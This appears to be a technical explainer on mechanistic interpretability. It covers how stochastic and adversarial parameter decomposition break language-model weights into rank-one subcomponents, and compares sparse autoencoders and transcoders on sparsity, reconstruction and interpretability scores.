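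In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) tested this on the toy model of superposition that stores five features in two dimensions. They gave the method 20 subcomponents. Five of them came to match the five columns of the weight matrix, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

The dot product of V and x does not show whether the network needs a subcomponent. In superposition, many subcomponents respond slightly to an input without affecting the output, and later layers can cancel the effect of a strong response. A more direct test is to ablate a subcomponent, by removing it or scaling it down, and check whether the output changes. But subcomponents interact, so one would have to test them in combination, and even 40 subcomponents have about 1.1 trillion subsets.

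The method therefore trains a second network to predict a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. If g = 0, ablating the subcomponent by any amount should not change the output. If g = 0.95, scaling it down by up to 5% should not change the output. If g = 1, it should not be possible to ablate it at all without changing the output.

### From a fixed budget to random ablation

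*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of the method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Each component in APD is a full set of weights for the whole network. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, instead of predicting the component's importance. It keeps the k components with the largest estimates and trains their sum to reproduce the network's output. A further penalty favours components of low rank.

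Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), the method of Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, replaced each of these elements.

| APD | Problem | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Components as large as the network | High memory cost | Rank-one subcomponents |
| Fixed number k of active components | The right k is unknown, and results depend heavily on it | Predicted importances with a penalty |
| Gradient estimates of importance | Often inaccurate | Training on actual ablations |
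| Penalty on the components' singular values | Shrinks the learned weights | No penalty on the size of the weights |

The saving in memory is large. The main decomposition described below has 38,912 subcomponents for about 28 million weights. Their vectors contain about 121 million numbers, fewer than five full-size APD components would need.

APD causes shrinkage, as L1 autoencoders do, because its penalty also falls when the learned parts get smaller. On the toy model of superposition, APD's components had about 90% of the correct length, whereas SPD's averaged 99.3% with five features and 101.0% with 40. Shrinkage does extra damage in a weight decomposition because the components have to sum to the original weights, so if the correct components are too small, others have to make up the difference.

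To train on ablations, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\,U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each subcomponent. A subcomponent with g = 1 always has a mask of 1, while one with g = 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. The reconstruction loss compares the original network's output with its output under the masked weights W′. One random draw per training step is enough, and nearly every draw gives a gradient to all subcomponents, including those that APD's top-k rule would leave out.

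It would be simpler to use g itself as the mask, but this would allow false decompositions. Suppose a weight matrix is the identity in two dimensions, so it returns every input unchanged, and the inputs lie at 0°, 60° or 120°. A false decomposition has one subcomponent for each of these directions, with U and V both equal to that direction. Each input then needs only one subcomponent. The three sum to 1.5 times the identity, so the decomposition also contains filler equal to −0.5 times the identity, which it marks as unimportant everywhere. For the input (1, 0), the output depends on which of the supposedly unimportant parts are on:

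| Unimportant parts switched on | Output |
|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) |
| All | (1, 0) |
| 60° only | (1.25, 0.43) |
| 60° and 120° | (1.5, 0) |
| Filler only | (0.5, 0) |

The output is correct if all the unimportant parts are on or all are off, but wrong if only some are on. Independent random masks expose this error, so training with them penalises the false decomposition. When Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey inserted an identity matrix into the toy model with two hidden dimensions, SPD correctly split the matrix into two subcomponents. APD failed on this model.

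### The importance minimality loss

The reconstruction loss alone would be lowest if g were 1 for every subcomponent on every input, because nothing would then be ablated. SPD therefore adds a sparsity penalty on the importances. For a batch of B texts with T token positions each, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write this importance minimality loss as

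$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{b,t}\sum_{l,c}\big|g^{\,l}_{b,t,c}\big|^{p}$$

The inner sum runs over all subcomponents c of all weight matrices l. The formula has the same form as an Lp penalty on latents, but it also works with p above 1, whereas in a sparse autoencoder, as shown earlier, p = 2 rewards splitting one latent into two weaker ones.

This does not work for importances, because they measure whether the network needs a subcomponent, not how large the subcomponent is. If a subcomponent splits into two equal halves, the network needs both, so each half has an importance near 1 and the penalty rises from about 1 to about 2 for any p.

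A small calculation shows that splitting a subcomponent in two can almost double the loss. Suppose a subcomponent with importance g contributes an amount a to the output, and the loss is the squared error plus λ|g|^p with λ = 0.01. A random mask between g and 1 causes an average squared error of a²(1 − g)²/3. With a = 1 and p = 2, the best importance is 0.97 and the total loss is 0.0097. If the subcomponent is split into two halves with independent masks, the best importance is 0.94 for each half and the total loss is 0.0187.

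The importance of 0.97 is also a kind of shrinkage, but it is mostly harmless because it only lets the mask fall as low as 0.97 and leaves the subcomponent's weights at full size.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey used p = 2 in most of their toy experiments. A disadvantage of p = 2 is that weak subcomponents keep small importances. In the calculation above, a subcomponent that contributes a = 0.1 has a best importance of 0.25. With p = 0.4, its best importance is 0, and the strong subcomponent's rises to 0.99.

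The 2026 version combines the two by lowering p linearly from 2.0 to 0.4 over the whole training run. The table shows how this changes the penalty on an almost unimportant subcomponent and an almost fully important one.

| Share of training completed | p | Penalty at g = 0.1 | Slope at g = 0.1 | Penalty at g = 0.9 | Slope at g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 1.80 |
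| 50% | 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.17 |
| 62.5% | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.59 | 0.96 | 0.43 |

At the start, the penalty pushes down nine times as strongly on an importance of g = 0.9 as on one of g = 0.1. By the end, it pushes almost four times as strongly at g = 0.1, which drives small importances to zero and has little effect on large ones. Unlike p-annealing in sparse autoencoders, this version keeps its coefficient constant. A fully important subcomponent adds 1 to the sum at every p, so the scale of the penalty changes less.

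Bushnaq and colleagues recommend keeping this schedule fixed and tuning the coefficient, which is usually one of the most sensitive settings. The decomposition collapses and reconstructs badly if the coefficient is too high, and too many subcomponents are active at once if it is too low. L0, here the number of subcomponents with g above zero, starts high and falls throughout training as p falls. Early in a run, the importance minimality loss therefore predicts the final L0 better than the current L0 does.

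The toy experiments with SPD show both failures. In a network that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, too low a coefficient made several subcomponents important for the same function. When the coefficient was too high, importances fell far below 1, the reconstruction error rose, and a part of the network that should have had 50 subcomponents split into about 100. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced most of this splitting to an implementation detail that had allowed masks to become negative.

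### From random to adversarial ablation

Random masks seldom produce the most harmful combination of ablations. In the identity example, they cause an average squared error of 0.0625, but the worst combination causes 0.25. The gap grows with the number of subcomponents. If 1,200 unimportant subcomponents each change an output by 0.001, half upwards and half downwards, the typical error under random masks is 0.01. Removing only the downward ones gives an error of 0.6.

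After training with random masks only, Bushnaq and colleagues could find permitted masks that made the reconstruction worse than random. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), therefore adds a second reconstruction loss in which an optimiser chooses the values of r to make the error as large as possible.

However, an unrestricted search can be too strict. The 1,200 small effects in the example could be ordinary interference between features, which a correct decomposition would have too. VPD therefore makes it hard for the optimiser to fit its masks to the noise on a single input. During training, it updates r three times per batch and carries the values over to the next batch, which contains different texts. For evaluation, it starts afresh on each batch, takes more steps, and uses the same values of r for every text in the batch.

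VPD also predicts the importances differently. For each subcomponent, SPD used a separate small network that took only that subcomponent's response at one position as input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) criticises this design using the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". When the model processes "manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first. If both have the same representation, each network has to give them the same importance.

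VPD instead uses one transformer that reads the inputs to all the weight matrices at all positions, including later ones, so it can tell the two apart. With the published settings, it has roughly 540 million parameters, about 19 times as many as the weights it helps to decompose. A powerful encoder would be a concern in a sparse autoencoder because it might find features that the network itself cannot use. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey consider this less of a problem here, because the transformer only has to predict which subcomponents the method can ablate.

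The full VPD loss has five terms. The coefficients are those for the language model described below.

| Term | Coefficient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction with adversarial masks | 0.5 | Keeps the output correct under harmful ablations |
| Reconstruction with random masks | 0.5 | Keeps the output correct on average and stops training from stalling early |
| Importance minimality | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Reduces the number of important subcomponents on each input |
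| Frequency minimality | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Separates unrelated mechanisms |
| Squared difference from the original weights | 10⁷ | Makes the subcomponents sum to the original weights |

Any difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents becomes an extra part with its importance fixed at zero. The masks can also switch this part on and off, so it cannot contain computation the network needs.

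### The frequency minimality loss

The importance minimality loss cannot separate two unrelated mechanisms if they fit into one rank-one matrix. Two mechanisms that read from different directions but write to the same one can fit, because their sum has rank one. If the network never uses both at the same position, one combined subcomponent has the same total importance as two separate ones. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent had one role when its response was strongly positive and an unrelated role when it was strongly negative.

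The frequency minimality loss breaks the tie by making each use of a subcomponent more expensive the more often the network needs it. If s_c is the sum of |g|^p for subcomponent c over all positions in the batch, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{c} s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)$$

The table compares one subcomponent that serves two mechanisms with two possible ways to split it, for a batch of 1,024 positions in which all importances are 0 or 1. It leaves out the division by 1,024.

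| Decomposition | Importance sum | Frequency sum |
|---|---|---|
| One subcomponent, needed at 512 positions | 512 | 4,609 |
| Two, each needed at 256 different positions | 512 | 4,099 |
| Two, both needed at the same 512 positions | 1,024 | 9,219 |

Halving the frequency lowers the logarithm by about 1, so the first split reduces the frequency term by about 1 for each of the 512 uses. The second split, which cuts a single mechanism in half, doubles both losses. VPD gives the frequency term half the weight of the importance term, so separating two mechanisms lowers the total penalty as long as they overlap at no more than about 44 of the 512 positions.

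VPD's loss penalises common subcomponents less heavily, relative to rare ones, than the quadratic frequency penalty that Smith and colleagues used for latents. VPD's batches have 32,768 positions. A subcomponent needed at half of them has a combined penalty of 8 per use, and one needed at 0.1% of them has a penalty of 3.5. Under the quadratic penalty with p₀ = 0.1, the penalties are 6 and 1.01. The logarithm in VPD's loss uses the number of positions where a subcomponent is needed rather than the fraction, so doubling the batch size raises the penalty per use by about 0.5.

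Bushnaq and colleagues support the logarithm with an argument about description length. A computer stores each subcomponent with finite precision, and b bits leave an error δ proportional to 2^(−b). If this error harms the output by about δⁿ at each position where the subcomponent is important, the total harm over s positions is proportional to s·2^(−nb). Keeping the total below a fixed limit requires

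$$b \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\log_2 s + \text{constant}$$

With n = 2, a subcomponent that the network uses four times as often needs one more bit. A description of the computation at every position must include the subcomponent s times, so the description's total length contains a term proportional to s log₂ s.

The argument requires importances to be exactly 0 or 1. It also requires a small error to have no effect where the importance is 0, and to do equal harm for every subcomponent and input where the importance is 1. None of these conditions holds exactly, and equal harm seems especially unlikely because subcomponents differ in how strongly they affect the output. The argument also does not determine how heavily to weight the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the formula largely by trial and error. They have no reason to think it is the best measure of simplicity, and they consider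 finding a general measure an open problem.

### Decomposing a 67-million-parameter language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large text collection. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices but not its embeddings. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were alive at the end, meaning their average importance exceeded 0.000001. The network needed an average of 205 of these live subcomponents (2.1%) at each token position.

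| Layer | Live subcomponents | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 |

An L0 of 205 is an average of 8.5 subcomponents per matrix, while most matrices can have a rank up to 768. How well the decomposition reproduces the network depends on the masks. The last column of the next table shows how much of its original training the network needed to reach the same cross-entropy.

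| Masks | Cross-entropy | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| 1 if g > 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| 1 if g > 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The cross-entropy of 2.94 is the one that corresponds to 205 subcomponents, because it is measured with the network running on those subcomponents alone. With random masks, the unimportant subcomponents still contribute at half strength on average. Bushnaq and colleagues note that they could have made the reconstruction with rounded masks almost perfect by training on it directly. They did not, because a decomposition can do well on this measure without reflecting how the network computes its output.

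The VPD paper also compares these results with the largest autoencoder of Gao and colleagues, which reached the equivalent of about 10% of training when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD reached similar or higher values while decomposing every layer. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 is a far larger model and the measure also depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

The decomposition does not withstand a long search for harmful masks. The table shows the KL divergence from the original predictions after different numbers of optimisation steps.

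| Steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, replacing the predictions with equal probabilities for all 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, by the formula in the first section. Some ablations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore destroy the network's predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues accept this as a limitation and expect that better training could make the decomposition considerably more robust. They also argue that complete robustness is unnecessary, since an optimiser can exploit harmless interference, and that a decomposition needs to withstand the ablations researchers are likely to make, for example to remove knowledge of a subject from the network. They do not know how much robustness this requires, which matters because they want to combine explanations of single inputs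 into an explanation of the whole network. This works only if the subcomponents needed for one input do not disturb the output on another.

### Extra capacity and different random seeds

Larger autoencoders and transcoders often split a broad latent into several narrower ones. VPD should be less prone to this, because random and adversarial masks would switch on the narrow parts at the wrong times, as in the identity example. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by varying the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original. The number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. In transcoders, the number of live latents grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

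A second test compared output directions between small and large decompositions, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In a transcoder with about 4,000 latents per layer, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in a transcoder with about 32,000. For VPD, the figure was 2.7% between the smallest and largest decompositions.

Although the number of subcomponents stays roughly constant, many of them probably differ from run to run. Even when only the random seed changed, the best match for a VPD output direction had an average similarity of just 0.48. The same average was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders with their usual training and 0.44 for those trained on the network's final output, as VPD is. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much the low similarity matters, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

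### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer BatchTopK transcoders on the same network. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured the rise in cross-entropy. VPD had a smaller rise at a given sparsity, whether they measured sparsity as active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed MLP output or total active parameters.

This comparison favours VPD, because VPD trains on the network's final predictions, while transcoders normally train to reproduce each MLP's output. The researchers therefore also trained transcoders to match the final predictions, in three settings. With clean inputs, each transcoder reads the original network's activations. With propagated errors, it reads activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. In the third setting, only one MLP is replaced at a time. The table gives the rise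 in cross-entropy for per-layer transcoders and VPD.

| Method | Same setting as in training | Different setting |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, clean inputs | 0.18 with 32 active latents, 0.23 with 16 | 2.9 to 3.5 with propagated errors |
| Transcoders, propagated errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| Transcoders, one MLP at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |
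| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 in all three settings | |

With matched objectives, VPD is no longer better at every sparsity level, and the best transcoders beat it in the setting they were trained for. Its remaining advantage is that it performs about equally well in all three settings. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders learn to compensate for errors specific to their setting, while VPD stays closer to the network's own computation.

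VPD's stability may also come from its training, which masks random subsets of the weight matrices and so already exposes it to conditions much like all three settings, while each transcoder trained in only one. A transcoder trained on a mixture of the settings might also be more stable, so the comparison does not show how much of VPD's advantage comes from decomposing weights.

In one test, VPD's subcomponents were about as interpretable as the parts of transcoders with the usual training, and more interpretable than those of transcoders trained on the final predictions. A language model saw several texts that activated a part and one that did not, and had to pick out the one that did not. VPD's scores required ignoring importances below 0.1, which hardly changed the reconstruction. VPD also decomposes attention layers, where transcoders have been hard to apply, an advantage this test does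 not measure.

### Mechanisms that are active on most tokens

One reader of the VPD work questioned whether it depends too much on subcomponents being rarely active. The most important mechanisms in a language model, such as those behind deception, might be active on a large share of tokens, and transformers may not be very sparse in general.

One of the researchers replied that VPD can find common mechanisms. For example, two subcomponents in the second layer of the 67-million-parameter model make attention heads attend to the previous token, and they are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. Removing the first greatly reduced several heads' attention to recent tokens. But the researcher conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many mechanisms in the same layer if the network used all of them at every position.

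The importance minimality loss favours giving each mechanism its own subcomponent, because the network then needs fewer subcomponents on average. Suppose two mechanisms in a matrix are each active, independently, at a random fraction q of positions. If each has its own subcomponent, the network needs an average of 2q subcomponents per position. If both subcomponents mix the two mechanisms, the network needs both whenever either mechanism is active, for an average of 2(1 − (1 − q)²), which is larger than 2q for any q between 0 and 1.

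| Share of positions q | Separate subcomponents | Mixed subcomponents | Saving from separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 50% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 33% |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.98 | 9% |
| 99% | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% |

The identity matrix in the toy model is the extreme case. SPD correctly found that the matrix needed two subcomponents, but any two that summed to the identity would have given the same loss. Separating mechanisms that are common but not always active still lowers the loss, but the researcher did not know whether training would find the separate subcomponents under realistic conditions.

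## Sparsity levels reached and their cost in reconstruction

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders at equal sparsity because any decomposition can lower its error by using more parts. The same problem affects comparisons between sparsity penalties. An autoencoder's L0 and reconstruction error both change with the strength of the penalty, so researchers train several autoencoders with each penalty at different strengths and plot error against L0 as a sparsity–reconstruction curve. The error normally falls as L0 rises, and the better penalty has the lower curve.

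### How to read the curve

The table gives points from two such curves. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained L1 and gated autoencoders on the residual stream of Gemma-7B at layer 20. The original model has a cross-entropy of 2.54, and "rise" is the increase over that value when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. "Alive" is the share of latents that are not dead.

| L0, L1 | Rise, L1 | Alive, L1 | L0, gated | Rise, gated | Alive, gated |
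|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.4 | 1.39 | 93% | 10.0 | 0.56 | 97% |
| 16.0 | 0.94 | 99% | 15.6 | 0.39 | 98% |
| 27.8 | 0.49 | 88% | 28.0 | 0.25 | 99% |
| 124.8 | 0.39 | 12% | 123.4 | 0.07 | 99.7% |

At an L0 of about 28, the gated autoencoder raises the loss by 0.25, about half the L1 autoencoder's 0.49. The gated autoencoder also needs fewer active latents for a similar rise in loss. With 15.6 active latents, it raises the loss by 0.39. Another L1 autoencoder, with an L0 of 46.4, raises it by 0.35, so interpolation suggests that L1 needs about 39 active latents to match the gated one, or 2.5 times as many. At many of the sites they tested, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that gated autoencoders needed half the L0 for the same loss recovered. They add that pruning the many weak activations of L1 autoencoders after training, which can be done with little compute, might close part of this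 gap.

The last row shows why the share of dead latents matters. The L1 autoencoder with 125 active latents per input did worse than the one with 46. Only 12% of the 196,608 latents in the first autoencoder were alive, so its usable dictionary had about 24,000. In a more extreme run, 3% of latents were alive at an L0 of 25.2, and the rise was 1.58, over three times that of the L1 autoencoder with an L0 of 27.8. The researchers found little pattern in which runs lost many latents. Apparent differences between penalties can therefore come from unlucky runs or from training that included a better remedy for dead latents.

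The layer and site affect the rise in loss even more than the penalty does. For gated autoencoders on Gemma-7B's residual stream with an L0 between 13 and 16, loss rose by 0.09 at layer 6, 0.21 at layer 13 and 0.39 at layer 20. A gated autoencoder on the layer 20 MLP output, with an L0 of about 24, raised loss by only 0.018 because the rest of the residual stream stayed intact.

A fair comparison also needs equal dictionary sizes, or a deliberate reason for unequal ones. Here the L1 autoencoders had 50% more latents than the gated ones, to make up for the extra computation in gated training, so the gap is not due to a larger gated dictionary. Training lengths should also be similar. These autoencoders saw about 1.2 billion tokens, while Gao and colleagues trained their largest one on 40 billion. For these reasons, curves can usually be compared within a paper but not across papers.

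### The comparisons of 2024

The gated result was the first of several in 2024 that lowered reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Gao and colleagues found that TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents had lower error than ReLU autoencoders trained with L1 at the same sparsity, and about the same error as gated ones. TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with the size of the dictionary.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues then compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK autoencoders on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of Gemma 2 9B at layers 9, 20 and 31. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 latents and had converged by the end of training on 8 billion tokens. At a given L0, JumpReLU consistently caused a smaller rise in cross-entropy than gated autoencoders, and a similar or slightly smaller one than TopK. The researchers plotted the gaps without listing values, and described JumpReLU as a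 mild improvement over earlier methods.

Dead latents probably do not explain why the gated autoencoders did worse. With the original loss, about 40% of their latents were dead at layer 20, even with resampling. But a second version with a norm-weighted penalty avoided this without resampling, and its curve was about the same.

BatchTopK came next. Bussmann and colleagues trained it on 1 billion tokens from GPT-2 Small, with 12,288 latents in the main comparison, and from Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384. It beat TopK on both models, as described earlier. Against JumpReLU the result depended on the measure:

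| Model | L0 | Lower squared error | Smaller rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 16, 32 and 64 | BatchTopK | BatchTopK |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 | BatchTopK | BatchTopK |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 and 64 | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |

On Gemma 2 2B at the two higher L0 values, the autoencoder that reconstructed the activations more accurately harmed the model's predictions more. The JumpReLU autoencoders may have been at a disadvantage because they used the same narrow gradient window of 0.001 as on Gemma 2 9B but had only an eighth as many tokens to average out the noise.

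### SAEBench and later work

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison under one set of conditions. They trained more than 200 autoencoders with seven methods, three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Each autoencoder was trained on activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B or Pythia-160M over 500 million tokens. The methods were L1, p-annealing, gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK, which also requires the first latents in the dictionary to reconstruct the input without the later ones.

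On Gemma 2 2B with 65,000 latents, the methods differed clearly in loss recovered when L0 was below 100. From best to worst, they ranked BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and L1. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most performed about equally well, and only p-annealing and L1 were still worse. The choice of penalty therefore matters most for very sparse codes, where each active latent has to account for more of the input.

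This ranking partly disagrees with the results on Gemma 2 9B, where JumpReLU was at least as good as TopK. The disagreement could be due to the different models or to the amount of training, since the earlier autoencoders trained on 16 times as many tokens. Both studies rank gated autoencoders below JumpReLU and TopK, and every study that included L1 found it worse than the newer methods. The evidence against L1 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any one of the newer methods.

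Karvonen and colleagues describe an L0 of 20 to 200 as the usual range, and most of the autoencoders in this section fall within it. Their released collection includes autoencoders with an L0 well above this range so that users can see how less sparse codes behave. The penalty used for Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, also from 2025, includes a target L0, so its developers could choose each sparsity level in advance.

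The new methods of 2026 have not settled how sparsity methods rank on reconstruction. At matched L0, the adaptive elastic net of Chaudhry and colleagues reconstructed worse than TopK. Yin and colleagues improved a released L1 autoencoder mainly by changing its activation function. Most of the progress since 2024 has likewise come from how an autoencoder selects and scales its latents.

### Larger dictionaries at the same L0

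At a fixed L0, a larger dictionary gives a lower error, because each input can draw on more specialised latents. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to this relationship for TopK autoencoders on GPT-4. With n latents, k of them active, the normalised squared error after training to convergence is approximately

$$L(n,k) = e^{\,\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \,\ln n} + e^{\,\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

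where α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. An error of 1 is what one gets by always predicting the mean activation. The formula gives these values:

| Latents | Error at L0 = 32 | Error at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Second term alone | 0.20 | 0.18 |

At an L0 of 32, using 512 times as many latents lowers the reconstruction error by 37%. With 131,072 latents, raising L0 from 32 to 128 reduces the error from 0.42 to 0.34. Getting the same reduction while keeping L0 at 32 takes more than 2 million latents. Because γ is negative, extra latents help more when L0 is higher. The formula holds only while k is small compared with the dimension of the activations, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that dimension.

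The second term does not depend on n, so according to the fit, some error remains however large the dictionary becomes. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that is much harder to model. The term describes the trend over the sizes they trained. It can't be a strict limit, because an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every input with a single latent.

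A larger dictionary can lower the error without giving a better decomposition. Gao and colleagues call comparisons of error across dictionary sizes unfair, because a larger dictionary can pass more information through the same number of active latents. The choice of which 32 latents are active can convey about 362 bits with a dictionary of 32,768 latents and about 650 bits with one of 16.8 million, before counting the sizes of the activations. L0 is 32 in both cases, so it does not reflect the difference.

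Training length also complicates the comparison. For autoencoders trained on GPT-4 activations, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the dictionary size, so a dictionary four times as large needs about 2.5 times as many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of every size on the same number of tokens, which may have left the largest furthest from convergence. The fraction of loss recovered and automated interpretability scores still generally improved with size.

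Feature absorption got worse as dictionary size increased for every method, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Absorption occurs when a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some examples because a more specific latent activates instead. For instance, a latent for words starting with S might activate on 95% of such words and miss the rest for no obvious reason. For most methods other than Matryoshka, removing a concept by switching off a fixed number of latents also became harder with larger dictionaries.

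Gao and colleagues found that, at an L0 of 32, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. With the same L0 and dictionary size, error may therefore be higher on a larger model than on a small one.

### What a good reconstruction score can hide

Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the model, with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent autoencoder. This recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 then performed like a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

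Both numbers describe the same rise in cross-entropy. The percentage is high because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage. In Gemma-7B, the damage from zeroing activations varies widely between sites. Zeroing the residual stream at layer 20 raises cross-entropy from 2.54 to 19.59, so a score of 98.2% would allow a rise of 0.31. Zeroing the MLP output at layer 13 raises it only to 2.59, so the same score would allow a rise of 0.0008.

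The percentage of loss recovered also makes large differences between methods look small. In the first table, the L1 and gated autoencoders with an L0 of about 28 recovered 97.2% and 98.5%, although the L1 autoencoder increased the model's loss by almost twice as much.

The compute measure, by contrast, can make a reconstruction look worse than it is. Returns to pretraining compute diminish, so a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute. For example, if loss were proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a model with a tenth of the compute would have a loss only 12% higher. The 10% figure therefore does not mean that the reconstruction lost 90% of what GPT-4 can do. It does mean that the reconstruction lost much of what GPT-4 gained late in training, which presumably includes many of the capabilities that researchers want to explain.

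A low squared error doesn't guarantee little harm to the model's predictions either, as the split result for BatchTopK and JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B showed. Gao and colleagues also found that, on GPT-2 Small at an L0 of 128, TopK autoencoders harmed the predictions less than autoencoders with the same squared error but other activation functions.

Cross-entropy can also be misleading. Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported an L1 autoencoder at the attention output of layer 27 in Gemma-7B with an L0 of 0.0 and a loss recovered of 121%. Almost no latents were active, so its output was nearly constant, yet the model's predictions improved. The researchers traced this to their text, which differed from Gemma's pretraining data. On that text, replacing these activations with their mean lowered the loss. The same effect could inflate scores that look normal, where it would be harder to notice.

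### Human and automated ratings

Neither curve measures whether a person can understand the latents. In the blinded study described earlier, gated latents scored only slightly higher than L1 latents, a result compatible with no difference. Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a similar study of JumpReLU, gated and TopK autoencoders, with L0 values close to 20, 75 and 150 at each of the nine combinations of layer and site. Five raters each judged one latent from each of the 81 autoencoders, and the three methods received similar ratings. With 135 ratings per method, the margin of error on a share near 50% is about 8 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

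Gemini Flash, a language model, wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's activations. Across 154 autoencoders, with 1,000 latents from each, the average correlation between predicted and true activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for gated autoencoders. The correlation varied far more among latents from the same method than between the two methods' averages. A randomly initialised autoencoder scored much lower but clearly above zero, so part of the score does not depend on training.

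Anthropic used two other automated tests in August 2024. In the first, Claude wrote pairs of sentences that were as similar as possible except that only one involved a certain concept, such as photosynthesis. Claude then saw examples that activated a latent and had to predict which of the two sentences would also activate it. In the second, Claude saw the top examples for two latents and had to decide which latent a further example belonged to. Every newer variant scored better than plain L1 at a given squared error. Anthropic considered the differences among those variants too small for its tests to resolve.

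These tests were not fully independent of the training loss. Anthropic had selected them partly because their scores improved when the loss fell in ordinary autoencoders with more latents or more training. The tests might therefore miss a change that lowered the loss but made the latents harder to understand.

The number of active latents affects the ratings more clearly than the choice among newer methods does. Gao and colleagues tried to describe each GPT-2 latent with short patterns of tokens, which generally worked best for autoencoders with many latents, few of them active. At similar L0, the descriptions predicted over 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly more false predictions. This is probably because TopK zeroes out weak activations, which often have little to do with a latent's main meaning.

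Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that a lower L0 often helped automated interpretability. Several of their other tests favoured less sparse codes:

| Test | What it measures | L0 that scored best |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model's description of a latent predicts where it activates | Often low |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept | Sometimes moderate |
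| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off a few latents removes an unwanted cue from a classifier | Sometimes moderate |
| Feature absorption | Whether specific latents take over examples from a general one | High |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as a city's country, and leave others alone | High, over 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off one concept's latents leaves other concepts intact | High, over 400 |

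They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. These values may be high because a very sparse autoencoder has to combine several concepts in one latent, which makes them hard to change separately.

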